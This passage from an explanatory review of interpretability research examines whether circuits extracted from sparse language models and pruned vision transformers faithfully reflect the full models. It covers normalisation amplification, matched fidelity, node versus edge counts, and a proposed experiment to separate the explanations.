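The circuit for the real pronoun task has a different fault. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so there the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. For example, if the name in an eight-token prompt has a value of 8 and the other tokens have values of 0, equal attention gives an average of 1, which is enough to carry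 the gender. Someone who read only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head doesn't attend more to the name than to other words.

Pruning also changed what some nodes represent. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node is negative at female names, but in the full model it is positive at male names. Another node, at the last word, encodes the gender of the first of the two names in the circuit, but doesn't depend on that name in the full model. A third node separates questions from statements only after pruning. These changes are possible because each node computes its value from other nodes, most of which the search has removed.

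The last test used prompts that weren't used in the search. Drori extracted circuits for the two-name task using only prompts with one male and one female name. Such prompts can be solved either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules disagree when both names have the same gender.

| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
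|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when rita was at the house, mia hugged | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time with mixed names and 81% of the time with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they had picked out the second rule. Circuits from other runs with the same settings behaved quite differently on these prompts.

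Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit predicted mistakes that the full model did make, but many of Drori's circuits predict mistakes that the full model rarely makes. A circuit's score on its own task doesn't show whether the full model makes the mistakes the circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance, but that only shows that the nodes matter, not that they do the same job in the circuit as in the model.

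### How normalisation amplifies a few nodes

Part of the problem comes from the normalisation step, which divides the residual vector by its overall size. Removing nodes usually makes the vector smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and the remaining nodes' contributions come out larger.

Suppose a model has 40 nodes that each add 0.5 to a coordinate that favours "her" over "him". Together they write 20. If the root mean square of the whole vector is 10, normalisation turns this into 2. Let the model add this number to the score for "her" and subtract it from the score for "him". A circuit that keeps only four of the 40 nodes writes 2 instead of 20. But if the circuit has also lost most of the other nodes, the root mean square may fall to 1:

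| | Full model | Four nodes, normalised afresh | Four nodes, original divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the coordinate | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided by | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Result | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "her" | 98% | 98% | 60% |

The four nodes seem to perform the whole task, although they provide a tenth of the signal in the full model. With the original divisor, the circuit would need 19 of the 40 nodes to reach Gao and colleagues' usual target loss of 0.15.

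Drori tested this by saving the divisors from a run of the full model and using them in the circuit. The circuits became much larger at a given loss, but not reliably more faithful. Circuits extracted this way did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 coordinates, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the search settings only once for each model and task, so either result could partly be luck.

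### Removing the other nodes in different combinations

Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed, but doesn't conclude the same about sparse training. The sparse models may well have simple mechanisms that this method misses. Drori also regrets setting removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, instead of to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but larger ones, with about 100 nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, so it isn't clear how far Drori's result carries over to other models.

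Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, suggests removing only some of the nodes outside the circuit, because errors can cancel when all of them are removed at once. Suppose three nodes add 1, 4 and −4 to the score of the right answer. A search that keeps only the first still gets a total of 1, so the circuit looks complete. Removing the 4 but leaving the −4 lowers the total to −3, which shows that the other two nodes matter.

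The commenter therefore proposes removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes or, more strictly, letting an adversary choose the subset that raises the loss most. The adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual inputs and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter expects this would also remove the need to fix the divisors, since a circuit couldn't depend on the rest of the vector being absent.

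Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition already uses adversarial removal, but it still failed under a long enough search, so it may be unrealistic to expect a circuit to pass such a test perfectly. Drori proposes choosing a measure of faithfulness first, then building a search around it, and only then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Nobody seems to have done this yet for language models.

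### Pruning an image classifier

Zhang used a stricter extraction method on a different kind of sparse model, a pruned version of DeiT-III. DeiT-III is a 12-layer vision transformer that cuts an image into 196 patches, treats each one as a token, and sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Zhang set 70% or 90% of the trained model's weights to zero, mostly using a method called Wanda.

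Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, then removes each neuron's lowest-scoring incoming weights. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores 1. Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first, while removing weights by size alone would remove the 0.1 weight first.

After pruning, the model trained for two more passes through the data to recover accuracy, with the pruned weights fixed at zero. Some versions learned from the image labels, and others from the original model's predictions (distillation). The versions trained on labels reached 80.4% accuracy at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%, compared with 83.7% for the original.

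This extra training could change the model by itself, so Zhang also gave it to an unpruned copy. One measure is how well a class's most influential neurons in the last layer separate its images from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In DeiT-III, the original model scored 0.853, the 70%-sparse one 0.791, and the unpruned copy 0.773. Pruning therefore slightly improved the score relative to the copy with the same training, but it slightly lowered the score in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B. These results don't suggest that removing weights gives neurons consistently clearer meanings.

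The distilled models don't need this control. An unpruned model already imitates itself perfectly, so distillation would leave it almost unchanged.

### Making the circuits comparable

For each of 100 classes, such as "zebra", Zhang extracted a circuit that had to decide whether an image belongs to the class. The search is similar to Gao and colleagues' but adds several safeguards.

The first concerns normalisation. Using the original divisors, as Drori did, was unstable during the search. Replacing nodes with their averages can make a token's vector much larger, and dividing it by a small original divisor then produces enormous numbers. In a trial, nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang therefore divides by the larger of the original and new divisors. In the four-node example, this clamp would divide by 10, not 1, so a circuit can't amplify its few nodes. If the vector grew to a size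 of 12, it would divide by 12.

Amplification also helps circuits more in some models than in others. Zhang took circuits that had been trained without fixed divisors and held the divisors at their original values. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model, 19.2 at 70% sparsity and 11.3 at 90%. Comparing circuits trained without fixed divisors would therefore have favoured the dense model.

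Another safeguard is to train each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Zhang shows why this matters with a test much like Drori's nonsense task, in which circuits trained on labels learned to give images of an unrelated class the target class's label. They did so with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the dense model's nodes. They couldn't learn random labels, which follow no rule.

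Finally, Zhang compares circuits only when they are equally faithful. Simple agreement with the model isn't a good enough standard. Suppose a model calls 30 out of 100 images zebras. A useless circuit that never says "zebra" agrees with it on 70 of them. Zhang therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

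For the useless circuit, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.7, so κ is 0. A perfect copy of the model's decisions has a κ of 1. For each class, Zhang finds the lowest κ that any model's circuit reaches and trims every other model's circuit down to that level. That level averaged 0.69 across classes, so the circuits only approximate their models.

### More modular weights and slightly larger circuits

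Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang treated each MLP as a network of inputs, neurons and outputs, divided it into 12 groups, and calculated the share of each group's connection strength that leads to other groups. The sum of these shares can range from 0 to 12, and a low sum means the groups are fairly separate. Zhang then repeated the measurement after shuffling the weights at random.

In the dense model, the real weights scored 0.27 lower than the shuffled ones. The gap was 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. It stayed at 0.27 in the unpruned copy, so the extra training didn't widen it. When Zhang shuffled only the remaining weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33, about the same as at 10%. Up to 70% sparsity, the added modularity therefore comes from the positions of the zeros.

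But the more modular models didn't have smaller circuits. Counted in nodes, their circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's:

| Model | Extra nodes, as a share of all nodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70% zeros, distilled | 0.57 points | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| 70% zeros, trained on labels | 0.75 points | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 90% zeros, distilled | 0.84 points | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| 90% zeros, trained on labels | 0.72 points | 0.23 to 1.19 |

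The model has 74,160 nodes, so these differences amount to about 420 to 620 extra nodes per circuit, a small increase over the roughly 11,000 in the dense model's circuits. The extra training explains some of the increase, but the 70%-sparse model trained on labels still needed 0.58 percentage points more of the model's nodes than the unpruned copy.

An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger difference, with circuits using 41.6% of the nodes at 70% sparsity and 29.0% in the dense model. That version lacked the clamp, matched fidelity, and an unpruned copy. Circuits already used 36.4% of the nodes at 10% sparsity, where pruning had removed very little, which suggests that much of the difference came from the extra training.

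The newer result also depends on the method. The distilled models' circuits looked smaller than the dense model's when Zhang evaluated them without the clamp, but the difference wasn't statistically clear. When the search processed all the images of a class first, the distilled 90%-sparse model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 points for the same 20 classes in shuffled order. So there is good evidence that pruning doesn't reduce the number of nodes in these circuits, but weaker evidence that it increases it.

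If the enlargement is real, it may occur because pruned models are more fragile, not because pruning spreads each concept over more neurons. Eight neurons in an early layer could identify a class almost as well at 70% sparsity as in the unpruned copy. Pruned models also lose more accuracy when random nodes are set to their averages, so a circuit might need extra nodes just to avoid damage. Zhang tested this explanation by replacing removed nodes with their values on an image of another class. The enlargement mostly disappeared at 90% sparsity, which fits the explanation, but it remained at 70%.

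Zhang's circuits do identify weights that matter for a class. In another experiment, Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights with no further training, then restored only the removed weights in one class's dense circuit. This undid about 94% of the damage to performance on that class. Restoring the same number of weights from outside the circuit, with similar pruning scores, undid 8%. Drori's circuits had no comparable test.

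### Nodes and edges

A circuit's size depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. For example, a circuit with four neurons, ten coordinates to read from and ten to write to has 24 nodes. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all 20 coordinates, which makes 80 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads two coordinates and writes to one, the circuit has only 12 edges, but there are still four neurons to interpret.

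Gao and colleagues' method widens this difference because it removes nodes but reports the number of edges. It counts every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes, whether or not the task needs it. A dense circuit might work just as well without many of its 80 edges, but the method never tests removing them individually. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal, but they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler.

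In Zhang's dense model, the circuits contain 22.8% of the weights, or 228 out of every 1,000. At 70% sparsity, 300 of those 1,000 weights remain, and the circuits contain about 71 to 74 of them, about a third as many as in the dense model. If the circuits had kept the same share of the remaining weights, they would contain only 68. The whole reduction therefore comes from the model having fewer weights, not from the circuits being more selective.

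Removing two thirds of the edges saves work for a reader who traces a signal by hand, but a reader who wants to know what each part represents still has as many nodes to interpret. The node count is an imperfect measure of that work because many nodes are residual coordinates, which needn't have a meaning. Zhang therefore also counted the attention heads and MLP neurons separately. The dense model's circuits used 7.3% of these, and the pruned models' circuits used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more.

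The choice can also decide whether two models appear to share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers whose weights were between 0% and 90% zeros to predict the next step of simple proofs. The circuits of a dense and a 75%-sparse model had low overlap, in some cases close to chance, when compared by groups of connections, but high overlap when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule had broken the ties the same way in both models. Much of the agreement between heads disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

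### Why the results differ

Counting edges instead of nodes can't fully explain why sparse language models have smaller circuits and pruned vision models don't, because Drori counted nodes too. However, Drori's comparison had neither Zhang's clamp nor its other safeguards, so the difference in nodes might shrink under a stricter method. The studies also differ in several other ways:

| | Sparse language models | Pruned vision models |
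|---|---|---|
| When weights become zero | During training | After training |
| Can the zeros move? | Yes | No |
| Share of zeros | 98.4–99.8% in Drori's models | 70% or 90% |
| Width | Much wider than the dense model | Same as the dense model |
| Activations | Most are zero | No limit |
| Task | Choose between two words or symbols | Recognise one class of photo |
| Nodes in a typical circuit | Tens | About 11,000 |

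The timing of the sparsity seems important. Sparse training tends to keep each concept in one or two coordinates. By the time a dense model is pruned, its concepts are already spread out, and two passes of gentle training with fixed zeros can do little to rearrange them. Still, Gao and colleagues' models also start out dense, so the two methods are not completely different.

Width and the number of zeros could matter just as much. A neuron in DeiT-III reads from 768 coordinates, so it still has about 230 inputs at 70% sparsity and about 77 at 90%. A neuron in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models has about four. Their models also have extra neurons and coordinates, which allow overlapping features to separate. Pruning a model of fixed width removes connections without adding neurons or coordinates.

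Yan and colleagues split a trained language model's matrices into sparse ones. At equal fidelity, their circuits usually needed fewer edges and fewer units than those of competing methods. This is evidence that sparsity added after training can still produce compact circuits if the method can also choose new coordinates, whereas Zhang's pruning has to use the existing ones.

It is less clear how much depends on images. Recognising a zebra probably takes many features that nobody can name, whereas choosing "he" or "she" takes very few. But pruning can also disrupt a language model's circuits. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and tested the pruned model on sentences like the one about John and Mary. All 26 attention heads in the known circuit were still there,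 but the heads that normally copy the right name now favoured the wrong one. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, well below chance. Faumi removed whole neurons, not individual weights, so this doesn't show what Zhang's method would do to a language model.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer to be sparse from the start. If its circuits had fewer nodes than those of a pruned model with the same width and number of zeros, it would matter when a model is made sparse, even for images. If they didn't, the cause could be the images, the width or the number of zeros, so the same comparison is also needed for language models.

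Drori's story models are small enough to make this practical. Someone could train a dense model with 1,024 coordinates, prune it afterwards, and compare it with a model of the same width that was sparse during training. Both should have the same number of nonzero weights, and enough of them that the pruned model still predicts text well. A third model could start from the pruned one and train for much longer, with the positions of its zeros free to change, to test whether the pruned model only lacked time to reorganise. Repeating the comparison at several widths would show how much the extra width contributes.

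The comparison would need to use the same extraction method on all of these models, with normalisation clamped, fidelity matched, and both nodes and edges counted. It should also test the circuits on Drori's same-gender prompts and by adversarially removing other nodes. If the circuits from the models trained to be sparse still had fewer nodes, sparse training would have simplified the computation as well as reduced the number of connections.
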